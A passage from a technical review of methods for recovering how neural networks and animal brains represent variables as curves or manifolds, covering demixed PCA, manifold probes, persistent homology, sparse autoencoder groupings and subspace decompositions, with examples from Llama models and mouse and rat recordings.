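The overall average is 17. The frequency adds or subtracts 5, the decision adds or subtracts 2, and these effects explain all four numbers. If the last number were 32, separate frequency and decision effects could not explain all four, and the remainder would be an interaction between frequency and decision. With time included, the data matrix X is the sum of a part that depends only on time, a frequency part, a decision part, an interaction part and noise.

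Demixed PCA then looks for directions that recover one part at a time. For the frequency part X_s, it minimises

‖X_s − F D X‖²

The decoder D compresses the full activity into a few components, and the encoder F expands them again. Since the target X_s contains only the effect of frequency, a decoder that also passes on the effect of the decision increases the error. To compute the solution in closed form, one predicts X_s from X by ordinary linear regression, applies PCA to the predictions, and keeps the leading directions as the columns of F. The method needs separate decoders and encoders for the reason given in the (z + ξ, ξ) example.

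In recordings of 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex during this task, the first six ordinary principal components explained 69% of the variance but mixed frequency with decision. Two common supervised methods, each with one component for frequency and one for decision, explained only 22 to 23%. Demixed PCA explained nearly as much variance as ordinary PCA with the same number of components, and almost every component depended on a single part. (Some decision components looked like derivatives of others, which small timing differences between neurons can produce.)

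Kobak and colleagues analysed three more datasets, one from monkeys and two from rats. In all four datasets, 65 to 90% of the variance that was not noise came from activity that changed over the trial in the same way whatever the stimulus or decision. Studies that plot only the effects of the task variables leave this activity out. Each component was spread over the whole population rather than confined to a separate group of neurons.

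The components still depend on how the researcher labels the trials. In the second monkey task, a square appeared on a screen, followed by another in the same position or the opposite one. The labels were the first square's position and whether the second square's position matched it. Demixed PCA found large interaction components, but these encoded the second square's position, which the two labels together determine.

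The method needs discrete variables, and every combination of their values must occur. This is easy to arrange in many experiments but hard in text. For example, separating the number of characters in a line from the number of words would require lines with five characters and ten words, which are impossible. Unequal numbers of trials can also change the measured correlation between neurons. In a toy dataset from Kobak and colleagues, two neurons had no correlation when each of four conditions had 10 trials, but a correlation of 0.8 when two of the conditions had 100. They correct for this by giving every condition the same weight. They also needed about a hundred neurons for good results. No linear decoder can separate two variables whose main directions coincide.

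### A perfect straight-line probe on a curve

An ordinary linear probe can predict a variable perfectly and still miss most of its representation. Suppose z takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the network encodes it as (z, z²). The five vectors, (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), lie on a parabola. A probe with weights (1, 0) returns the first coordinate, which is z itself, so its R² is 1 even though it ignores the second coordinate.

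The variance along the probe's direction is 2, and the variance along the other coordinate is 2.8. The probe therefore does not capture 58% of the variance, even though all of that variance is due to z. It also gives the same reading, 0, for (0, 0) and (0, 4), although the network's activity never reaches (0, 4). A straight path from the vector for −2 to the vector for 2 passes through (0, 4).

A second probe, with weights (0, 1), would read z² just as well. A researcher looking only for z would have no reason to try it, and there are infinitely many functions of z to try.

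### The Manifold Probe

Modell's Manifold Probe searches for those functions. It assumes the additive model from the previous section, x = φ(z) + η(ξ), where φ(z) is the point on the curve for z and η(ξ) is the effect of everything else. The probe writes the curve as a sum:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

Each feature f is a function of the variable, such as z², and each u is the direction along which the network encodes that feature. The probe finds the features first, then the directions.

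An ordinary probe has a fixed target and adjusts only its weights. The Manifold Probe adjusts the target as well, choosing f, w and b together to minimise

Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f J(f)

The first term is the error in predicting the feature from the activations. This error would be zero if f were zero everywhere, so the method requires f to have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1 over the data. Each new feature must also be uncorrelated with those already found. The second term discourages large weights. The third is a smoothness penalty, J(f) = ∫ f″(z)² dz, which is zero for a straight line and increases as f curves more. Without it, a flexible f could fit chance patterns in the sample.

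The problem looks hard because f could be any function, but it reduces to finding eigenvectors. Modell builds f from m fixed basis functions, f(z) = β·h(z), so that only the coefficients β are unknown. In his experiments these are cubic B-splines, smooth bumps that each cover a short range of values. The smoothness penalty becomes βᵀSβ for a known matrix S. For any particular f, the best w comes from ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights and has an explicit formula. Substituting that formula leaves an expression in β alone, and the solutions satisfy

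Mβ = νΣβ

where M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S, A = X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀ and Σ = HᵀH/n.

The rows of X are the n activation vectors and the rows of H are the basis functions' values, both with their averages subtracted. Multiplying a list of targets by A gives the ridge regression's predictions for them, so Hᵀ(I − A)H measures how badly the activations predict each possible feature. The eigenvectors, ordered from smallest eigenvalue ν to largest, give the features from most to least predictable. With both penalties set to zero, ν is the feature's total squared error and 1 − ν/n is its R² on the training data.

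To find the directions, a second regression predicts the activation vectors from each feature, x ≈ u f(z) + c. The constraints on f make the answer simple:

u = (1/n) Σᵢ f(zᵢ)(xᵢ − x̄)

This is an average of the centred activation vectors, weighted by the feature. Again, we use w to read the feature from the activity, and u gives the direction in which the activity changes with the feature.

On the parabola, the probe would find f₁ = z/1.41 and f₂ = (z² − 2)/1.67. The activations predict both perfectly, and the smoothness penalty puts f₁ first because it is a straight line. The second regression gives the directions (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.67). Multiplying each function by its direction and adding the results gives (z, z² − 2), which is the original parabola shifted so that its average is zero.

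The strengths of the two penalties must still be chosen. Modell prefers to alternate between fitting w with f fixed and fitting f with w fixed, using a standard statistical criterion to choose the penalty from the data at each step. He proves that for suitable penalties this alternation reaches the same solution as the eigenvectors.

### Release dates and places in Llama 2-7b

Modell tested the probe on two datasets that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected to show that linear probes can decode time and place. One contains 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the other 17,381 places in the mainland United States. He gave Llama 2-7b short strings such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", recorded the residual stream at the last token of each, and fitted the probe to half of the examples.

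For release dates, the most predictable feature at every layer was almost exactly the year itself, so the probe did about as well on its best feature as an ordinary linear probe for the year. The probe also found several other predictable features. At layer 16, rotating the top five features to make each one zero over most of the range produced features that roughly separate the decades. Their R² values on the held-out works were 0.44, 0.42, 0.39, 0.37 and 0.34. These scores are moderate, but a probe for the year alone would not have found this structure.

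The best feature for places was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, which the earlier study had used. Three features stood out at every layer. After a similar rotation of the top 32 features, many picked out individual states. It seems natural for a model trained on text to separate Texas from its neighbours more sharply than a map would, though Modell doesn't test this explanation.

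He also tried to change the model's answers. For 1,400 held-out works, 200 from each decade, he prompted the model to complete a sentence about the release date. He took the point for a target year on the fitted three-dimensional curve, multiplied it by 100, and added it to the activation vector at the last token of the title. He repeated this for 70 target years at each of the 32 layers and measured the probability of an answer within two years of the target. The intervention worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade. It became much less effective after layer 15 and had no effect from layer 20 on. The model still almost always answered with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

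The success varied a lot with the target year. Under the additive model, changing the year from 1975 to 1990 would require adding φ̂(1990) − φ̂(1975). Adding φ̂(1990) multiplied by α = 100 instead moves the activity far beyond the curve. The result is therefore good evidence that the model's answer depends on these directions, but weaker evidence that it depends on position along the curve.

### When the variable is related to everything else

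Modell's proof that the probe recovers the curve assumes that z and ξ are independent in both regressions. If they are dependent, the averages for each z also reflect other things that change with z, as word count does with line length. The probe then recovers a curve that mixes these effects with that of z, and more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error.

Let the activity be the vector (z + ξ, ξ), where z and ξ each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If z and ξ are independent, the second regression correctly gives u = (1, 0). If their correlation is 0.5, it gives u = (1.5, 0.5). The weights (1, −1) read z perfectly in both cases, so the error can't be detected from R². But adding the incorrect u to the activity changes ξ as well as z, and any effect on the output could come from either.

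In a more severe version of the problem, probing yields a curve for a variable that the network doesn't encode. If the activation is just ξ, and the correlation between z and ξ is 0.9, a probe for z reaches an R² of 0.81. Language might cause this in the places dataset. Spanish place names are common in the Southwest, so a direction for Spanish words would become part of the fitted map even if the model didn't encode the places' locations.

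The method also assumes many more examples than dimensions, which Modell estimates could mean tens of thousands of examples for the largest current models. With fewer examples, he suggests reducing the dimensions with PCA first, though this could discard a feature that has little variance.

### Scoring one shape against another

The Manifold Probe lets the data determine the shape. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, instead have the researcher propose several shapes and score each one. A shape enters as a rule for the distance d between any two values. The method then looks for a linear map W, usually into three dimensions, that gives the activation vectors those distances, by minimising

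Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs of examples, where y is the variable's value on a scale from 0 to 1. On held-out examples, the score is the stress:

S = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

A stress of zero means that the map reproduces every distance. Take the days of the year, with 1 January at 0, 1 July near 0.5 and 31 December at 1. The candidate shapes make different predictions about which days should be close:

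| Shape | Distance rule, with δ the difference in y | 1 January to 1 July | 1 January to 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 1.41 | 2 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 2 | 0 |
| Clusters, one per season | 0 within a season, 1 otherwise | 1 | 0 |

Tiblias and colleagues used questions about time to test these shapes, logarithmic versions of the line and semicircle, and another form of the circle. Each prompt described three people doing something at different times and ended with an incomplete sentence, such as "The first person that took a bus was". The variable was the time associated with the correct person. They tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

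On most tasks, the same shape fitted best in all five instruction-tuned models. Dates fitted a circle. Durations and the frequencies of events fitted a logarithmic line, on which the step from days to weeks is about as long as the step from months to years. The years of historical events between 1900 and 2000 fitted a semicircle. For cities around the world, a sphere fitted better than a flat map. The logarithmic result is the least secure because the durations in the prompts were spaced logarithmically, which Tiblias and colleagues say could have produced it.

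The scores of different shapes were often very close. Establishing a clear winner for each task took 500 rounds of resampling, and Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model may hold several valid representations at once. Some of the near-ties may have a simpler explanation. W can stretch or discard axes, so it can turn an ellipse into a circle. With only twelve months to place, W also has the same freedom as a probe fitted to 31 date averages, and can usually arrange the months on a line, a circle or a random scatter. Holding out sentences doesn't remove this freedom if the same months appear in the training set. Randomly assigned labels did give much worse scores, which shows that the method doesn't fit arbitrary labels, but not which shape the model uses.

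The shapes also fit well in models that can't do the task. Qwen2.5-3B had a better score for the circle of dates than Llama-3.2-3B, yet it answered 36% of the questions correctly, which is close to guessing among three names, while Llama answered 81% correctly. Better-fitting shapes went with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.51) only among the three Llama models that performed above chance. In Llama-3.2-3B, adding noise to two dimensions the method found made the answers less accurate, while the same noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. So the model's accuracy depends on those two dimensions, though noise would reduce it whether or not their circular shape mattered.

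### The choice of variable, layer and linear map

A supervised method finds a shape for the variable it is given, even if the shape belongs to a related variable. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examines this in language models doing arithmetic, where many quantities share directions at the final token. Most of the shapes that its probes recovered for one quantity came from another. The inputs to a column of a written calculation sometimes had their own shapes, but the column's output digits and carries never did. Having its own shape didn't make a quantity more likely to affect the answer.

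The researcher also chooses which token and layer to examine. Tiblias and colleagues found that dates in Llama-3.2-3B lay on a circle at the date token but formed clusters by the end of a prompt that asked who was born in summer. Neither shape is the model's only representation of the date. Steering also may not work at the layer with the highest probe score. In Llama 2-7b, probes predicted release dates more accurately over the first half of the layers and about equally well after that, but steering stopped working by layer 20. One likely reason is that the model had already copied the date to later tokens, so changing it at the title came too late.

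All of these methods use linear maps, and most work best if the variable's effect adds to the effects of everything else. A network could instead encode line length z as +z in prose and −z in computer code. Anyone who knew the kind of text could read the length exactly. With equal amounts of each, however, the average activity for every length is zero, so PCA on the averages finds nothing. A linear probe has an R² of zero, and the Manifold Probe finds no feature of z that it can predict. Demixed PCA could detect the encoding as an interaction, but only if the researcher had labeled each text as prose or code.

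## Recovering a variable from the shape of activity alone

Every method in the previous section needs the true value of z for each activation vector. Unsupervised methods use only the vectors. They look for a shape that the vectors form, and the researcher then works out which variable, if any, corresponds to position on that shape.

Neuroscientists have tried this on mice running back and forth along a straight track with water at both ends. They recorded the hippocampus, a region known to encode location, with calcium imaging, which makes active cells light up under a microscope. Each vector held the cells' activity in one short time bin. Without using the animals' positions, the researchers found that the vectors formed a few dense clusters, which the activity visited in a repeating cycle. It passed through one cluster twice per cycle, and closer analysis split that cluster in two. They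 compared the clusters with the mice's behaviour only after this analysis. Some clusters corresponded to drinking or turning at a particular end of the track, and the two halves of the split cluster corresponded to running in opposite directions. Within each half, the vectors lay along a line, and a vector's place on the line gave the mouse's position.

The researchers repeated the analysis on the anterior cingulate cortex, where there was no obvious variable to look for. Drinking at either end of the track produced the same cluster of activity. The line for running corresponded to how far the mouse had got through its current run, in either direction. This "trajectory phase" explained 67% of the variance in activity, compared with 48% for elapsed time and 40% for speed and acceleration together. A researcher who tested only for position on the track could easily have missed it.

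### Neighbour graphs

On a curved shape, the straight-line distance between two far-apart points is misleading because the line leaves the shape. Distances between close points are more reliable, so many methods start by linking each point to its nearest neighbours.

Eight points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 are 0.77 from their nearest neighbours and 2 from the points opposite them. Linking each point to its two nearest neighbours forms a loop. The shortest route between opposite points along this loop has four links and a length of 3.06, close to the 3.14 between them along the circle. Isomap computes the shortest route between every pair of points, then places the points in a few dimensions so that their distances match these route lengths as closely as possible. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* applies Isomap to the activity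 of head-direction cells in mice. The angle around the resulting ring served as an estimate of head direction, and the cells' tuning to this estimate matched their tuning to the real direction.

Laplacian eigenmaps, the method behind the track results, uses only the links. It gives each point i a number yᵢ and minimises the sum of (yᵢ − yⱼ)² over all links, so that linked points get similar numbers. The numbers must average zero and have a fixed variance, which rules out giving every point the same number. The solutions are eigenvectors of the matrix Λ = Δ − Ω, where Ω has a 1 for every link and Δ has each point's number of links on its diagonal. For the eight points, the two best solutions are the cosine and the sine of 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. At the first point, for example, the cosine is 1 and both neighbours have 0.707. Multiplying by Λ gives 2 × 1 − 0.707 − 0.707 ≈ 0.59, and at every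 other point the result is also about 0.59 times the point's own value. Plotting the cosine against the sine puts the points back on a circle.

The researcher must choose the number of neighbours. If each point is linked to six, the shortest route between opposite points falls to 2.61 because some links cut across the circle. A single wrong link between the ends of a C-shaped curve would turn it into a ring. Two popular plotting methods, t-SNE and UMAP, also work from neighbours, and Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues warn that t-SNE in particular tends not to preserve the overall arrangement.

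For simple behaviour, the choice of method may hardly matter. Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues applied seven methods, two of them linear, to 225 hippocampal cells from a mouse running around a circular track. All seven produced a loop, and one dimension was enough to decode the mouse's position almost as well as possible. The team also estimated the intrinsic dimension by counting the points within a distance r of a given point. Doubling r roughly doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. The estimate was about two, although a single angle describes the mouse's position on the track. Either noise or a second variable can thicken a ring and raise the estimate.

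### Persistent homology

A plot that looks like a ring may owe its hole to the plotting method. Persistent homology looks for holes in the original space, or in a moderate number of principal components. It works with a threshold that starts at zero and grows. Whenever two points are closer than the threshold, the method draws an edge between them, and whenever three points are all joined to each other, it fills in the triangle. With the same eight points:

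1. Below 0.77 there are no edges, so there are eight separate pieces.
2. At 0.77 each point joins its two neighbours. The eight pieces become one, with a hole in the middle.
3. At 1.41 each point also joins the points two steps away. Triangles fill in along the rim, but the hole stays open.
4. At 1.85 points three steps apart join up. Some triangles now span the centre, and the hole closes.

The method records the hole as a bar from 0.77 to 1.85. Small accidental gaps in a noisy cloud of points usually open and close quickly, so their bars are short. A full barcode also has bars for separate pieces and for enclosed voids, like the inside of a balloon. A ring, a sphere and a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) each have one long bar for pieces. The ring's only other long bar is for a loop, the sphere's is for a void, and the torus has two more for loops and one for a void.

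Gaps in the data can hide a real loop. If one of the eight points is missing, the loop doesn't form until the threshold reaches 1.41, and its bar shortens from 1.08 to 0.43. If two adjacent points are missing, the loop never appears, because the edge that would complete it is added at the same threshold as the triangles that fill it in.

No fixed length separates long bars from short ones, either. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* uses a common rule that sorts the bars by length and cuts at the largest gap. If the lengths are 1.1, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.15, the rule keeps the first two. Pure noise also has a largest gap, so a comparison with shuffled data is safer. In the paper's simulations, the method's success also depended on the number of cells in the dataset.

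### A ring for head direction and a torus for grid cells

Neuroscientists turned these ideas into a decoder for head direction. They recorded cells in the thalamus of seven mice foraging in an open space and kept every cell, regardless of what it responded to. Using persistent homology, they found one loop and no void in the activity. They then fitted a smooth closed curve through the activity vectors, marked it off in equal lengths, and assigned each vector to the nearest mark.

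The marks closely matched the measured head direction once the researchers had chosen a starting point and a direction of travel. The marks also predicted the cells' firing on held-out data better than the measured direction did. The activity may therefore follow the animal's own estimate of its direction, including any errors in that estimate, although camera measurement errors could also contribute to this result. Position on the ring accounted for 94% of the covariation between cells, so a second variable could explain little more.

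Grid cells are a harder case because each one fires at many places, which form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Cells with the same spacing and orientation belong to one module. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) studied six modules in three rats, with 65 to 149 cells each in the main open-arena analyses. They reduced the activity to six principal components and computed barcodes. Every module had the four long bars of a torus. To test whether the bars depended on relations between cells, they shifted each cell's spikes in time by a separate random amount, which destroys those relations. None of 1,000 such shuffles produced a bar as long.

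Each of the two loops gives an angle, and together the angles specify a position on the torus. In the open arena, this position predicted firing better than the rat's actual location in five of the six modules. The torus persisted on a wheel-shaped track that distorted the cells' firing patterns. It also appeared in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep.

The explanation of the torus isn't settled. Gardner and colleagues attribute it to connections within the network. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that rhythmic activity is also key to the torus appearing.

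### What shape leaves undetermined

Suppose φ maps the values of a variable z onto a representation manifold M, and let h be any continuous relabelling of those values with a continuous inverse. Then φ∘h⁻¹ maps the new labels onto the same manifold without changing any activation vector, so we cannot tell from the vectors alone whether the variable is z or h(z). For example, a curve that represents temperature equally represents the logarithm of temperature in kelvin, or any other quantity that always rises with temperature.

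Length along the curve of neural activity can be used to estimate a variable, but only if equal steps in the variable cover equal lengths. On a ring, the estimate is then correct except that the starting point and direction are arbitrary. On a line, the scale is arbitrary too. The head-direction ring met this condition, but the researchers could confirm that only by comparing the estimate with the measured angle. If a network placed z at a distance z² along a line, the method would estimate 0.25 when the true value was 0.5. A rank correlation would miss this error and be perfect, because the estimates would still be in the right order.

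The shape of activity also can't distinguish variables that always change together. For a mouse that runs in one direction at a steady speed, position, elapsed time and distance to the water all correspond to the same line. Running in both directions separated position from trajectory phase in the cingulate cortex, and variations in speed separated phase from time. Researchers don't need to name a variable before searching for it, but they always name it through a later comparison of this kind, and they can still get the name wrong if they haven't thought of the right candidate and measured it.

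Topology can at least exclude candidates, since a closed loop can't be the representation manifold of a quantity that runs from a minimum to a maximum. But inferring the shape of the outside variable directly from the shape of the activity is risky. When a rat moves across a floor, the activity of one grid cell module lies on a torus. The grid pattern repeats across the floor, so places one full period apart share a point on the torus, and the module's activity doesn't determine which repeat the rat is in. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* found the torus even in head-fixed mice running on a wheel, where the behaviour alone would suggest a single dimension.

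### Why language models need a further step

A single grid module may encode mainly one variable, but a language model's residual stream holds many in superposition, which changes the shape of the activity. If the activity is the sum of two rings in separate planes, and their angles are unrelated, the vectors form a torus. Four such rings form a four-dimensional torus. Twenty points are enough to outline one ring, but covering all combinations of four rings equally finely takes 20⁴, or 160,000 points. A close neighbour of a vector must then come from a text that is similar in every respect at once, and such texts are hard to find.

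*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard manifold learning assumes each point lies on one manifold. Methods for language models therefore first split the activity into parts. They differ mainly in how they define these parts.

### Groups of sparse autoencoder directions

An SAE splits activity into thousands of directions. Engels and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a group of these directions may together represent one multidimensional feature, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. They grouped the directions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions.

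Bhalla and colleagues examined how an SAE represents a curve. For the ring of eight points, it could learn two directions that span the plane and use both for nearly every point, which they call capture. (This also requires a constant offset, because SAE coefficients can't be negative.) The SAE could instead learn eight directions, one for each point, and use one at a time, which they call shattering. Shattering takes up more of the dictionary but needs fewer active coefficients, which the sparsity penalty rewards. Dilution is in between, with many directions covering overlapping stretches of the curve and several active at each point.

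A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with low reconstruction error can provably capture a manifold of extrinsic dimension k if its dictionary contains k directions that span the manifold's subspace and no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. This limit is 1/3 for a flat ring (k = 2) but only about 0.05 for a manifold with k = 10. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder that searches for the best directions, unlike the encoders in real SAEs.

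To test SAEs on data with known answers, Bhalla and colleagues built 128-entry vectors from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, with a few manifolds active at a time. SAEs with 512 directions came closest to capturing the manifolds when they could use about four coefficients per vector, and did worse with fewer or more.

The results were less clear in language models. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and compared them on nine variables, including age, temperature, colour and years. The variance explained kept rising as they used more directions, well beyond the curve's extrinsic dimension. A few directions would have been enough if the SAEs had captured the curve, so this suggests dilution. For the years variable, most SAEs had some directions that were active for years ending in a particular digit, and others that represented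 the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a direction for cold weather that is active at one end of the temperature curve, and one for extreme heat at the other. Someone reading these labels one at a time would have no reason to suspect a continuous scale.

Dilution also explains why cosine similarity is a poor way to form groups. Two directions that span a plane can be at right angles, and two that cover distant parts of a curve need not be similar either. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which directions are active together. Let sᵢ be +1 if direction i is active and −1 if it isn't. They fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

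p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs and the second over single directions. The term hᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly i and j depend on each other when all other directions are held fixed. If Jᵢⱼ is 0.5, for example, switching j on multiplies the odds that i is active by e², or about 7.4. Co-activation alone doesn't measure this direct dependence, since two directions may be active together only because both tend to be active with a third.

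Directions in a group have positive couplings under capture, because they are active together, and negative couplings under shattering, because when one is active the others are not. The method therefore groups directions by the strength of their couplings, regardless of sign, and uses PCA to check whether each group has low-dimensional structure.

On the artificial data, the couplings clearly separated the known manifolds when the SAE could use about 8 to 16 coefficients. In a small test on Llama, Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant directions for each of three known variables (colours, days and temperature) and tested how well five similarity measures regrouped them by variable. Ising couplings separated the groups clearly, while cosine similarity failed. A much simpler measure, the probability that one direction is active given that another is, did about as well as the Ising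 model.

The method, run without labels on a whole SAE, found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a curve that nobody had been looking for, which appears to encode how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues don't report how many known curves the method misses or how many of its groups have no clear meaning, so the few striking plots could have come from a large number of candidates. They acknowledge that dilution, which they found in Llama, mixes positive and negative couplings and makes groups harder to recover. They describe grouping after the fact as a workaround until researchers develop SAE-like methods that look for curves directly.

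### Mixtures of local regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activation space into thousands of regions. Each region k has a centre μ_k and a small set of directions W_k along which activity varies locally, so a vector in that region is

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

where z gives the local coordinates and ε is noise. Fitted to a ring, the model would produce a chain of short, nearly straight pieces. The region gives the approximate position on the ring and z refines it. Fitting means choosing all the centres and directions to make the observed vectors as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million vectors per fit, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten local directions in each.

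Some regions covered a broad theme, such as film genres, and others a single word, such as "National". Related regions tended to be close together. For example, happiness and surprise had regions in the same neighbourhood. Shafran and colleagues checked the three nearest neighbours of 670 regions. For 61%, at least one neighbour was on the same theme, and for 20% all three were. This is weaker than the mouse results, because sharing a theme doesn't put regions in order along a variable, and someone must still connect the regions the method finds.

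Shafran and colleagues also tested whether changing the parts that correspond to a variable changes the model's answers as intended. These are the accuracies for Gemma-2-2B:

| Variable | Regions | SAE | Best supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a place | 85.7% | 71.7% | 84.2% |
| Language | 64.0% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| Country | 60.0% | 56.1% | 67.7% |
| Position of the answer in a multiple-choice question | 80.2% | 64.9% | 92.0% |

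Using only the centres hardly changed the scores for continent, language and country, but it lowered the score for the position of the answer to 39%. Some variables therefore correspond to which region a vector is in, and others to where it lies within the region. The regions came from unlabelled data, but a supervised procedure chose which parts to change for each variable, so the scores show that the regions are useful for locating a variable one has already named, but not that the method would have found it on its own.

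In another comparison, judges found 96% of a typical decomposition into regions interpretable, weighted by the size of each part, compared with 29% for SAEs. But they probably applied an easier standard to the local part of a region, checking whether the nearest examples had something in common that the farthest ones lacked. For SAEs, they checked whether a written description of each direction fitted the text.

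### Splitting the space into subspaces

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) look for orthogonal subspaces that each hold one variable. Their method rotates the activation space, divides the new axes into blocks, and adjusts the rotation so that each vector lies as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within every block.

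To see why this could work, suppose that two unrelated variables have ten values each, and that each variable has its own plane. In 50 random samples, nearly every sample shares its value of the first variable with another sample, so its nearest neighbour in the first plane is at distance zero. A block that takes one axis from each plane mixes the variables, which can give 100 combinations, so most samples have no exact match. Minimising nearest-neighbour distances therefore favours blocks that keep the variables apart.

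Information theory also helps justify the method. The total dependence between the blocks is the sum of their entropies minus the entropy of the whole space. Rotating the space doesn't change its entropy, and smaller neighbour distances generally mean lower entropy within the blocks, so the method makes the blocks less dependent on each other. It starts with small blocks of equal size and merges any two that still share too much information.

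Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had identified several variables and the circuits that use them. They replaced the activity in one block at a time with activity from a text in which the variable had a different value, and measured how much the output changed. If one block holds the variable, nearly all of the effect should come from replacing that block. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and close to 1 if a single block has all of it.

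The average over five tests was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for groups of SAE directions and 0.21 for random blocks. Huang and Hahn consider scores above 0.6 satisfactory. However, the 0.71 comes from the settings that did best on these same tests, so it is probably somewhat too high. The average also includes corrections for each block's size and variance. Without them, the SAE groups did better on two of the five tests.

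Huang and Hahn labelled each block by taking a vector, searching about a million others for those most similar to it within that block, and looking at what their texts had in common. In one layer, separate blocks corresponded to the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. Some small blocks had no clear meaning. The method finds the subspace in which a variable such as position varies, but not the curve the variable follows there. One could look for the curve by building a neighbour graph within the block, where fewer other variables would interfere.

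The method also gave results in larger models. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts that stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asked it to complete the same sentence. The model followed the prompt and answered "Literature" about 60% of the time. When they replaced the activity in one 256-dimensional block with activity from a prompt about an invented person, the model followed the prompt every time, as if it no longer had its own knowledge of Planck. A different block, with 64 dimensions, mattered only for following the prompt.

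### The units these methods assume

None of these methods requires a list of neurons or features with known meanings, but all of them make some assumption about how activity is organised:

| Method | What it assumes | What the researcher sets | A case it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour graphs and persistent homology | Nearby vectors have similar values | Cells or layer, measure of distance | Many variables at once |
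| Groups of SAE directions | Activity is a sparse sum of directions | Dictionary size, sparsity | Directions that serve several curves |
| Local regions | Space divides into nearly flat patches | Number of regions, dimensions in each | Variables that combine freely |
| Orthogonal subspaces | Each variable has its own block | Smallest block, threshold for merging | Variables that share a subspace |

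The last method would fail on the animal model that Bushnaq imagined, because its animals and attributes share one subspace and no rotation could put them in separate blocks. Local regions have a different problem, because each region's centre is a position in the whole space and so reflects everything the activity encodes at that moment. If any of the 7 days of the week can occur with any of 100 topics, and the day and the topic move the activity by similar amounts, the model may need up to 700 regions, none of which would represent Monday in general.

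The neuroscience studies come closest to doing without units, but they still relied on anatomy and prior selection. The head-direction researchers kept every cell they recorded, but they recorded from a nucleus already known to contain head-direction cells. Gardner and colleagues first sorted cells into modules by their firing patterns in the arena and excluded cells that also responded strongly to head direction. In one module, they found the torus during slow-wave sleep only after restricting the analysis to 69 cells that fire in bursts. The choice of distance measure is also an assumption, since stretching an axis can change which points are neighbours. Gardner and colleagues rescaled every cell's activity to the same variance, which gives quiet cells as much influence as active ones.

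For language models, these methods replace one assumption about units with another. They still improve on treating each direction as a separate concept, because the new assumptions allow for curves and the researcher can vary them. A curve that appears in SAEs of different designs, and also in a subspace found by a different method, is unlikely to come from the settings of any one of them. Bhalla and colleagues made part of this comparison and found that individual directions differed a great deal between SAEs, but the arrangement of points on a given manifold was very similar across them. Some similarity was inevitable because all of the SAEs had learned to reconstruct the same vectors. Agreement between methods with different assumptions would be stronger evidence.

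## Following a variable as a computation unfolds

The methods in the last two sections show where a network's activity lies for each value of a variable. If the network tracks the variable, its activity must also move to the place for the new value whenever the value changes during a single run.

Suppose a network reads a series of plus and minus signs and has to keep a running total. For the series + + − − +, the total goes 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, while the number of signs read goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Activity that tracks the total has to turn back at the third sign, and after the fifth it should be at the same point on the curve as after the first. Blanks in the series also separate the total from elapsed time, because time passes during a blank but the total stays the same.

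A high probe score doesn't guarantee that activity follows the variable within a run, because most of the variance may lie between runs. Suppose three runs have average totals of 0, 10 and 20, and the total within each run is always one above or one below its average. A probe that gave only each run's average would miss every change within the run but still have an R² of 0.985. To test whether activity follows these changes, researchers should compare moment-to-moment changes in the probe's reading with changes in the true value.

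### Fixed points and line attractors

A recurrent network applies the same rule at every step, x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)), where x is the activation vector and u is the input. For a constant input, a fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed that these points could explain how trained networks work. In discrete steps, their method starts from states the network visits and adjusts each one to minimise

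q(x) = ½‖F(x, u) − x‖²

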